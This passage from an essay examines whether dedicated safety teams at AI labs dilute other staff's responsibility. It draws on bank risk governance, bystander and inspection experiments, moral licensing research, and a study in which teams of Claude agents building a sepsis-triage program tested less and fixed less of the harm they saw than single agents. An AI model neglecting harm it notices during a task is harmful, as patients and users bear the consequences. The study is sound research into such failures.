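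The model is widely used. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure for financial institutions was 96%. The IIA issued a new version on 8 July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* (2026) names boards as the main audience for it. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the basic division of work is the same. Operational managers still own the risk, and auditors may give advice but not take management decisions.

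The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Companies apply it in such different ways that they are hard to compare. Schuett also quotes a common criticism, from Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A project leader who knows that both a specialist and an auditor will look at the work has more reason to relax than one who expects a single check.

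Airlines try to prevent this by making one person at the top answer for safety. US rules require an airline to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for safety. A safety manager coordinates the search for hazards and reports to that executive, but does not take over that responsibility. The person who has to answer for an unsafe aircraft can therefore ground it or pay for its repair. Airlines also have licensed pilots, strict regulators and independent crash investigators, so their good safety record doesn't show how much the accountable executive contributes.

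### Who would own the risk at an AI developer

Schuett proposes that responsibility at a research lab should start with the senior researchers who lead individual projects, then pass up through managers of broader research areas to an executive such as the chief scientist. He advises against splitting the top job between two or more executives, because this can dilute responsibility. The people who answer for safety would also answer for making models more capable. But the plan doesn't assign responsibility to ordinary engineers, who would own the safety of a reward change only if the project leader insisted on it.

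For large technology companies, Schuett recommends widening the duties of the existing risk team, under a single chief risk officer. Schuett thinks a new team just for AI risk would be less desirable because it "could lead to a diffusion of responsibilities". The worry seems to be that two teams of specialists would overlap, rather than that a safety team would make other researchers feel less responsible. Schuett says that research labs, which usually had no risk team in 2022, could create one or give the work to people in other teams.

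The dedicated safety teams that labs already have don't fit neatly into the model. Schuett thought that technical safety teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them the second line's duties. Schuett places a company's lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for ensuring that it obeys the law, and in the second if they only advise. By the same test, safety researchers who train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests belong in the first line, because they are building part of the product. They are checking their own work if they also test those refusals and advise on the release.

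The European Union has brought similar ideas into its guidance for AI developers. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each company that signs the code must adopt a safety framework that includes "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated".

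Under the Code's eighth commitment, the board oversees the risk, the executives and managers whose work creates the risk own it, specialists support and monitor them, and others provide independent assurance. Signatories also agree to give these people adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a separate heading for each of these promises.

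A company can meet the promise about responsibilities largely by naming people in a document, but a regulator can much less easily see whether its researchers take more care. There has also been little time to find out. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What went wrong at British banks

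After the financial crisis and a scandal over the rigging of Libor, a key interest rate, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), is scathing about the three lines model, which many banks had adopted with regulators' encouragement. It concluded that the model "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security." The report found that responsibilities had become blurred and that officers in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, whom the banks paid for bringing in revenue. It also found that much of the system had turned into box-ticking, in which people followed the process without using their judgement.

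One of the Commission's warnings closely resembles the argument against safety teams. It wrote that a bank which doesn't keep the duties of compliance staff distinct from those of the people they check may end up "absolving the front line from responsibility for risk." The Commission thought everyone in a bank should be responsible for following both the letter and the spirit of regulation, and that a compliance department would struggle to ensure compliance alone because banks are so complex. An AI lab has the same problem if its specialists don't know the details of each training run.

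The Commission was also wary of involving specialists early, because it thought compliance staff who helped to develop a product could find it harder to check it independently later. This complicates OpenAI's argument that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models. A specialist who helped to design a training run knows it better than an outsider would, but may have to criticise their own advice when reviewing it. A lab could have one specialist work with the builders and another review the result, though that takes more staff than many safety teams have.

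Bankers might have behaved just as badly without any compliance staff. Retail banks offered high rewards for selling products, and employees who didn't sell faced pressure and the risk of dismissal. These incentives gave employees a reason to mis-sell regardless of who else was checking. The Commission also wrote that banks "appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator", which suggests that without a compliance department they would have relied on someone else.

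The Commission drew on testimony and documents from an industry that had just failed, at a peak cash cost to taxpayers of £133 billion. It did not compare banks that used the three lines with similar banks that didn't. Its report is therefore good evidence that the model can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the model made front-line staff less careful.

The Commission wanted banks to keep the three lines but separate them properly, and to make a particular outside director personally responsible for protecting each control department's independence. A bank would need the outside directors' agreement to dismiss its chief risk officer, head of compliance or head of internal audit. Even so, the Commission thought reorganisation alone was very unlikely to succeed.

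Some auditors disagree with this emphasis on separation. The Chartered IIA's *New lines*, from the UK's professional body for internal auditors, argues that worries about "blurred" lines have too often been an excuse to reinforce silos. It reads the 2020 version of the model as describing roles and relationships, so one person or team may hold a mix of roles. Combining roles would suit a small AI lab, but it also makes it easier to lose track of who has to explain a failure.

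Banks have tried putting specialists next to the people who take risks, much as some labs embed safety staff. According to a Risk.net article, *The three lines of defence*, bankers liked the aim of getting front-office staff to think like risk managers, but said that embedding risk controllers among those staff had been costly and had left the front line top-heavy. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among the banks that responded by either adding intermediate lines or assigning people according to what they did. Some banks still doubted that the model had improved their risk culture.

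### Risk officers with and without power

If the problem was the specialists' low status, banks with more powerful risk officers should have done better. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, using data from 1995 to 2010 on 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

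Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each company in each year into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether they were an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

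They then measured tail risk, the risk of very large losses, by averaging the returns on each company's shares over the worst 5% of days in a given year. The average loss on these days was 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the average loss from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, tail risk was 10.6% lower at companies that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis. Companies with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better profits in those years.

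Appointing a chief risk officer was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble. The share of companies with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. In the sample as a whole, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. An AI lab could record similar facts about its head of safety, including rank, pay relative to the head of research, and how often a board committee meets to discuss their work.

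However, a cautious bank might both avoid risky investments and give its risk officer a high rank, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, to account for lasting differences between banks, and still found the link. They couldn't fully rule out that a bank had become more cautious and changed both at once, although further tests suggested that this did not explain the whole result.

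Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's other findings suggest that a bank's culture matters a great deal. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli also looked for evidence that strong risk managers had kept banks away from the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Banks with higher risk management scores held less of these securities, but the difference was no longer clear after accounting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

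The study supports giving specialists power, but it doesn't show that this power made traders feel more responsible. A strong risk officer could reduce losses by blocking dangerous trades even if traders kept proposing them. That would still be good for the bank, but at an AI lab the same approach would work only for faults the safety team could find itself.

### Making named executives liable

The Banking Standards Commission also wanted to change what bank leaders stood to lose. Leaders had escaped blame by saying that they didn't know what was happening, or that everyone had taken the decision together. According to the Commission, some had an incentive to stay ignorant in case the regulator called. In its view, responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned" (quoted in the Bank of England's 2013 response). The Commission proposed assigning every key responsibility to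 a particular senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The Commission had wanted managers to prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped this idea in 2016 and left the burden of proof with regulators.

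In principle, making executives personally liable should also make the people below them take more responsibility. An executive who may have to explain a failure has a reason to ask project leaders what they checked, and the project leaders then have a reason to ask their staff. But the executive also has a reason to collect paperwork that would look good in an investigation, and staff may learn to produce it instead of looking for problems. This would be the same box-ticking that the Commission complained of, with more serious consequences for mistakes in the paperwork.

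Evaluations of the regime rely largely on opinions. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, published an evaluation in which most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were reporting on themselves to their regulator, and there were no similar British banks outside the regime to compare them with.

The government later became less enthusiastic about the regime's details. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a response to a 2025 consultation, argues that several legal requirements have added to firms' costs without further improving governance or conduct. The Treasury and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable. The consultation received 58 responses, many from the firms that bear the costs.

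By contrast, the Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, argued in its *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) that Parliament should strengthen the regime, because before it existed no senior figure had answered for the losses at banks such as RBS and HBOS. This claim goes somewhat further than the Commission's finding that there had been a few isolated penalties, which rarely reached the very top.

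The regulators have already made the changes that don't need a new law, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms used to have 12 weeks to obtain approval for a senior manager's temporary replacement. Under one of the changes, they have 12 weeks to apply, and the replacement can carry on until the regulator decides, according to the law firm HFW (2026). Anyone filling in must follow the conduct rules for senior managers, so someone is still accountable while the post is vacant.

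Further changes need an act of Parliament. Under the Treasury's plans, regulators could let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of asking for approval first. Much of the detail about statements of responsibilities would move from the law into the regulators' rulebooks, where it would be easier to change. Senior managers would remain personally accountable. A few respondents warned against cutting the number of senior roles too far, since this could leave gaps or place too much on those who remained.

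### Evidence about everyone else's conduct

Certification is the part of the regime that applies to staff whose position is most like that of capability researchers. It covers people who rank below the senior managers but could do significant harm to the firm or its customers in their jobs. Their employer must assess whether they are fit for the job and issue a new certificate every year.

Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted to remove certification from the law and saw no clear evidence that it made individuals more accountable. Large firms described thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought it supported a culture of accountability below senior level. The government agreed with the majority and plans to let regulators design a lighter system. These opinions don't show how certified staff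 behaved, and the annual assessment could still make a few people more careful, even if it is tedious.

Mortgage lending offers evidence closer to front-line work. Ellul and Yerramilli describe a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders with relatively powerful risk managers made mortgages that were less likely to default. Loan officers may have chosen borrowers more carefully because they expected somebody to object. But the risk managers might also have tightened the lending rules or turned down bad applications themselves, which would also lower the default rate.

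Schuett cites a study by Carcello and colleagues (2020) that better isolates the effect of a check by comparing audited and unaudited business units within the same company. The study used a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Because the study measured perceived risk, we can't tell whether the audits led managers to fix problems or gave them the misplaced sense of security that the Commission described.

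A more direct test would be to count how often traders or loan officers reported their own mistakes or turned down risky deals unprompted, before and after their bank strengthened its risk department. Losses and defaults are easier to count, but they depend on both what front-line staff did and what the specialists stopped them from doing.

The Commission's most practical idea for changing front-line conduct was for risk and compliance staff to contribute more to front-line employees' performance reviews, as they had begun to do at some banks. It objected to front-line employees contributing to the specialists' reviews, because that would make the specialists less free to challenge them. The equivalent at an AI lab would be for safety staff to contribute to capability researchers' reviews, but not vice versa.

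## Do people do less when others share the responsibility?

Banks and product teams differ from one another in too many ways to show whether people do less because somebody else shares the job. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested this more directly by giving people the same problem and changing only who else could deal with it. They have usually found that each person does less when others could act. But a lab that forms a safety team also makes some people responsible for acting, and far fewer experiments cover that.

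### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students at New York University to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and plead for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other students could too. None of them could find out what the others were doing.

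Of the students who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported the seizure before the man's voice cut out, about two minutes after he started to speak. The figure was 62% with one other witness and 31% with four. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students.

Darley and Latané suggested that the witnesses shared both the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping. Each could also assume that someone else had already gone for help. An engineer who assumes that the safety team must be checking for false claims is making a similar guess.

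Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did, although the response rates show that it had. A capability researcher could just as sincerely deny that a safety team had changed their behaviour, which is a good reason to count checks and reports as well as asking people how responsible they feel.

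The man having the seizure needed only one witness to help. If each of *n* witnesses acts independently and has a probability *p* of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one witness that is 85%. With two it is 1 − 0.38², or 86%, and with five it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Going from one witness to five cut each person's chance of helping by almost two-thirds but barely changed the man's chance of getting help. The help would have come later, though. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone witness had about a 50% chance of having helped within 45 seconds, while a group of five had no chance.

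This calculation is less reassuring for an AI lab. Any of the students could report the seizure, but if only one engineer knows that a reward has changed, nobody else can make up for that engineer doing less. The calculation also assumes that people act independently. If five researchers all skip a check for the same reason, such as a shared belief that the safety team does it, they are no more likely to find the fault than one researcher.

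### Obvious emergencies and doubtful ones

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, though it is modest on average. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). If helpfulness followed a bell curve, a typical person with others present would be about as helpful as someone at the 36th percentile of people who were alone.

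The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, reported in The Psychologist, participants could go to help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a real emergency sooner and more clearly when it is dangerous.

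Footage of real street fights supports this. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in, so most people did nothing. The footage doesn't show what each person would have done alone, so individuals may still have done less because others were present.

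If a model had plainly begun to do damage, many people at a lab would probably react, as bystanders did in the street. An odd test result is more like the case of the skinny man, because the danger is doubtful and waiting seems harmless. But Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who weren't strangers, and researchers at a lab usually know each other. These experiments don't show how large the effect would be at a lab.

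### Searching less carefully

Many faults in AI models stay hidden until someone looks for them, so experiments on inspection are a closer comparison than the seizure experiment, where nobody had to search for the problem. The inspection experiments concern "social loafing", which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards with defects already marked in red, supposedly found by a robot whose inspection was staged. The marks covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the pictures but missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

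Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same amount of each picture. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a safety check could get worse without any change in time sheets or staff surveys. The finding is fragile because the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

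The students and the robot still did well together. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and with the students' extra finds the pair caught about 98%, compared with about 80% for a student alone. The robot's accuracy more than made up for some lost attention. But if the robot had caught only 20% of defects and the students had wrongly believed it was excellent, the pair could have done worse than one person working alone. They would have caught about 73%, assuming the students found 66% of the defects the robot missed, as they did here.

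Cymek and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects. At a lab, the safety team often reviews work second, so its members may also check less when a builder has a good record.

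In an earlier experiment, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) asked participants to watch an automated system for failures, either alone or at the same time as a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When participants with partners expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and two people found more failures than one. A lab could give similar feedback by planting faults and telling each builder and each specialist how many they had caught.

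### How many guards are too many

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire, and that planners were too quick to assume that more guards meant more security. Hiring more guards increases the chance that one of them secretly works for the attackers. People at a site that seems well protected may also take more risks, and each guard may shirk, believing the others will stay alert.

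Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical example of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table uses the same formula as for the seizure, treating effectiveness as the chance that a guard stops an attack.

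| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, a site with five guards is less secure than a site with one. If each guard relaxes only slightly, adding guards improves security with almost no downside. Bunn noted that Sagan hadn't recommended against hiring more guards, and found no public data on how much guards relax. He proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged, though guards who know they are being tested have less reason to shirk.

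Bunn also thought adding guards could make each guard more effective. Guards at some US plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a researcher who is alone in doubting a launch may keep quiet, but may speak up if a safety team is likely to back them. The engineers who wanted pictures of the damage to the shuttle Columbia had no such support.

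### Asking one person to keep watch

One remedy for shared responsibility is to assign the task to one person. Meta has tried this with code review, in which one engineer checks another's changes before they go into use. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how the company treated review requests sent to a whole team as a bystander problem, and designed a system to choose one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. The company also monitored how long reviewers spent on each change, in case they began approving changes without reading them.

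Moriarty (1975), *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, tested this idea at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. A researcher left a portable radio on a beach blanket and walked away, and an accomplice stole it. When the owner hadn't spoken to the people nearby, only one in five intervened, according to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'*. People who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. Moriarty also staged suitcase thefts in New York cafeterias and found a similar difference in who stopped the thief.

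A small request got people to look for trouble as well as respond to it, so an AI lab might get more from asking a named researcher to watch for false claims than from reminding everybody to be careful. *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) reports that, during preparation for another theft experiment, people intervened only if they had agreed beforehand to keep watch. However, in the main results, people intervened more when the victim stood to lose more.

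A general position of responsibility can have a similar effect. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) staged a choking fit during a group task. Participants the researchers had named as group leaders were quite likely to help, while those named as subordinates generally didn't. The leaders' role was to run the task, but they seem to have treated an unrelated emergency as part of that role. This fits Schuett's proposal that project leaders should own the risks of their projects. It also suggests that a lab shouldn't expect much from the researchers below them unless those researchers have duties of their own.

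Moriarty's experiments are good evidence about the person who agrees to keep watch, but not about everyone else. Someone on the next blanket who overheard the request might have felt free to stop paying attention. Critics worry that a safety team has the same effect on other researchers. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one of the bystanders was an expert.

Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure experiment with 179 students. Women responded more slowly when other bystanders were present, and more slowly still when one of them had medical skills. Both effects were particularly strong among women who readily accepted reasons for denying responsibility. Other bystanders didn't significantly slow men down. When a bystander had medical skills, students were less likely to help directly but more likely to report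 the emergency.

Darley and Latané had tried something similar, leading women to believe that the other witness was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five women reported the seizure, in an average of 60 seconds, compared with 62% of the women who thought the other witness was an ordinary man. Five people are too few to show much, but Darley and Latané sensibly suggested that an expert made so little difference because reporting an emergency doesn't take any medical skill.

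Together, these experiments suggest that having an expert available may change what people do more than whether they do anything. An engineer who works alongside a safety team may be quicker to report a strange result but slower to investigate it. This could be an improvement if the team has the skill and time to investigate, but it is a loss if only the engineer could have found the cause.

### A team of AI agents with a safety lead

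*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on the same tasks, repeating the coding tasks about 30 times for each arrangement. The agents ran on five of Anthropic's Claude models and could write code, test it and pass work to one another. This is somewhat like randomly assigning AI researchers to teams with and without a safety specialist, which no experiment has yet done.

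In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers tested each program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal required catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals. Each program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught.

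Either a single agent or a team of nine did the whole job. The team's project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

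The pattern was different when the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at looking after safety in a team.

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it cause harm, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents, saw harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4.

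On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain most of the gap in the sepsis task but little of it in the news task. Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them but did not manipulate them.

The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. In one arrangement, the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how each arrangement changed the safety score compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the five models.

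| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat for the team | no clear change | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | no clear change |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

A safety lead helped greatly on the sepsis task but not on the news task. Having both a lead and a document was the most reliable arrangement overall. The two seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested their programs more and fixed more of the harm they found. The document had little effect on these behaviours, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious when building their own parts.

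In the most telling comparison, the researchers told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem they saw, whichever part it came from. This did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The results support the defenders' view that a duty shared by everyone is easily neglected. However, the safety lead was one of the builders, so the coding tasks support naming a lead within the team rather than hiring a separate safety team.

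Srinivasan and colleagues tested a more independent specialist in a third set of tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from harmless to clearly unethical. They added an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, another Claude model scored proposals from teams with this lead higher on ethics than a single agent's.

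AI agents are an imperfect stand-in for people. They don't get tired, worry about promotion or build trust in a colleague over years. They are also trained to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that ignores a fault in someone else's part may be obeying the manager rather than leaving the work to others. The experiments show that dividing up work can lead a team to neglect safety even when nobody has a career at stake, but they can't show how much human researchers would neglect it.

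They also don't show what the other coders did once there was a safety lead. The published results record only whether *any* agent tested the program or tried to fix it, so a lead who did all of this alone would improve the score even if the other seven did less than before. The researchers labelled each agent's behaviour separately, so they could probably answer this question from their existing records.

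### Bystander or guardian

Specialists who join a safety team are much more like people who agree to watch a stranger's radio than people who overhear a seizure, because they have accepted a particular duty. People who accept such a duty tend to look harder and act more often. Whether the specialists look out for problems across the whole lab depends on what they have agreed to watch, just as a sunbather who promises to keep an eye on a radio hasn't promised to watch for swimmers in trouble.

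If a safety team's job is vague, the researchers who build the models probably believe the team is competent but can't see what it is doing. Both conditions have made people do less in at least some experiments. A list of what the team tests would show the builders what it covers, but they may still relax too much, as the students did when a robot showed them exactly what it had found. The list would therefore work better if named builders were responsible for the remaining checks and each person got feedback on what they caught.

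A variation on Moriarty's experiment would test the critics' claim more directly. The owner of the radio would ask one person to watch it while someone on a neighbouring blanket listened. The researchers would then record what the listener did when the thief arrived and the person asked to watch did nothing. If listeners intervened less often than people who had heard no request, asking one person to watch would have made others nearby less watchful.

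## Does an organisation's good conduct license its members to care less?

People in the bystander experiments held back because somebody else might act. In moral licensing, people relax because they have already done something good, which makes them feel entitled to a lapse or sure that nobody could call them careless. An engineer might skip checking a model's outputs, even knowing that nobody else will read them, because they feel the lab has done its share by paying for a safety team.

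### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes psychologists' two main accounts of licensing. On the moral credits account, a good deed improves a person's opinion of themselves, so they can do a bad one and still feel decent. An engineer who spent last week helping to write a safety test might skip this week's samples, knowing it's a lapse but feeling they have earned it.

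On the moral credentials account, the good deed changes how the later act looks. The engineer sees skipping the samples as a careful person's sensible decision rather than a lapse. In theory, this happens only if both acts concern the same kind of conduct and the second is open to interpretation. Much safety work fits that description, since it's usually a matter of judgement whether 20 samples are enough.

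The credentials account comes from three experiments with Princeton students that Monin and Miller (2001) reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. In the first, some students judged whether five insulting statements about "most women" were right or wrong. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group saw no statements. All then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company and rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher scores favoured men. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men in the "some women" group and 4.6 for men who saw no statements. Women's answers differed little between the groups.

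In the second experiment, 132 students chose between five job applicants, one of whom was plainly the strongest. When that applicant was a white woman or a black man, students were later more likely to say that a different job suited a man or a white person (4.8, compared with 4.4 when the strongest applicant was a white man). Choosing the best candidate is very weak evidence of being unprejudiced, but it seems to have been enough to make students more willing to express these preferences.

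Monin and Miller then tested whether the good deed reassured the students themselves or only their audience. A second experimenter, who supposedly knew nothing of the first choice, handed out the second task. The students favoured a white officer for a police job about as much as when one experimenter ran both tasks. This suggests that people can license themselves in private, but the study had only 30 students in three groups.

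### A shrinking effect

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average licensing effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.31). Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. Journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect, so an average that relies on published work will tend to be too high.

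When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, one method reduced the estimated moral licensing effect to 0.18 and another to −0.05, which is practically zero. They thought the first estimate might be too high and the second too low.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have also been discouraging. Ferguson and colleagues report that a large project across many laboratories found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in Monin and Miller's original work. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the job applicant experiment with 932 Americans and found almost no effect for race and an effect in the opposite direction for gender. Since 2001, Americans may have become warier of saying that a job suits a man, which could explain part of the difference.

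The broadest test came from a class of doctoral students at Berkeley. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) randomly selected studies they could run online and repeated each with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings they checked, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, only 8% showed licensing, 72% showed no clear effect, and 20% showed moral consistency, in which people who have behaved well continue to do so.

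Running everything online may have weakened the effect. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average licensing effect was 0.65 when other people could directly see what participants chose and 0.13 when nobody could. After correction for publication bias, these fell to 0.51 and about zero. Rotella and colleagues conclude that people relax mainly once they have shown others that they are good. The result for observed participants is based on 11 effects and 546 people, and the margin of error includes zero.

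If they are right, a safety team gives builders little licence inside the lab, because their colleagues know who did the safety work. It might give more licence to an executive talking to reporters or regulators, who tend to judge the lab as a whole.

Ferguson and colleagues analysed a wider sample of 217 effects, including some from studies that weren't designed to find licensing. They found reliable licensing in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating (g = 0.25), but not in studies that measured good acts, such as giving to charity. Existing theories don't readily explain this, because doing less good is usually easier to excuse than doing harm. For a lab, the finding suggests that licensing is more likely to tempt engineers to say they read 50 samples when they read ten than to stop them from volunteering for extra checks.

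### When somebody else did the good deed

Most of these experiments concern a person's own good deeds, but a capability researcher does nothing for safety merely by working at a lab with a safety team. The team's work could license that researcher to care less only if members of a group take credit for what the group does.

*Vicarious Moral Licensing* (Kouchaki, 2011) offers some support for this. In its five studies, people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes after other members of their group had behaved without prejudice. However, these studies extend the same line of research on prejudice that others have struggled to replicate.

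A field experiment by List and Momeni (2021), *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, is closer to the situation at a lab, because the employer did the good deed and List and Momeni measured how its workers did their jobs. They hired more than 1,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images of text. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and they received part of their pay in advance to make cheating tempting. A worker could take the advance and leave, or skip an image by falsely reporting that it was unreadable.

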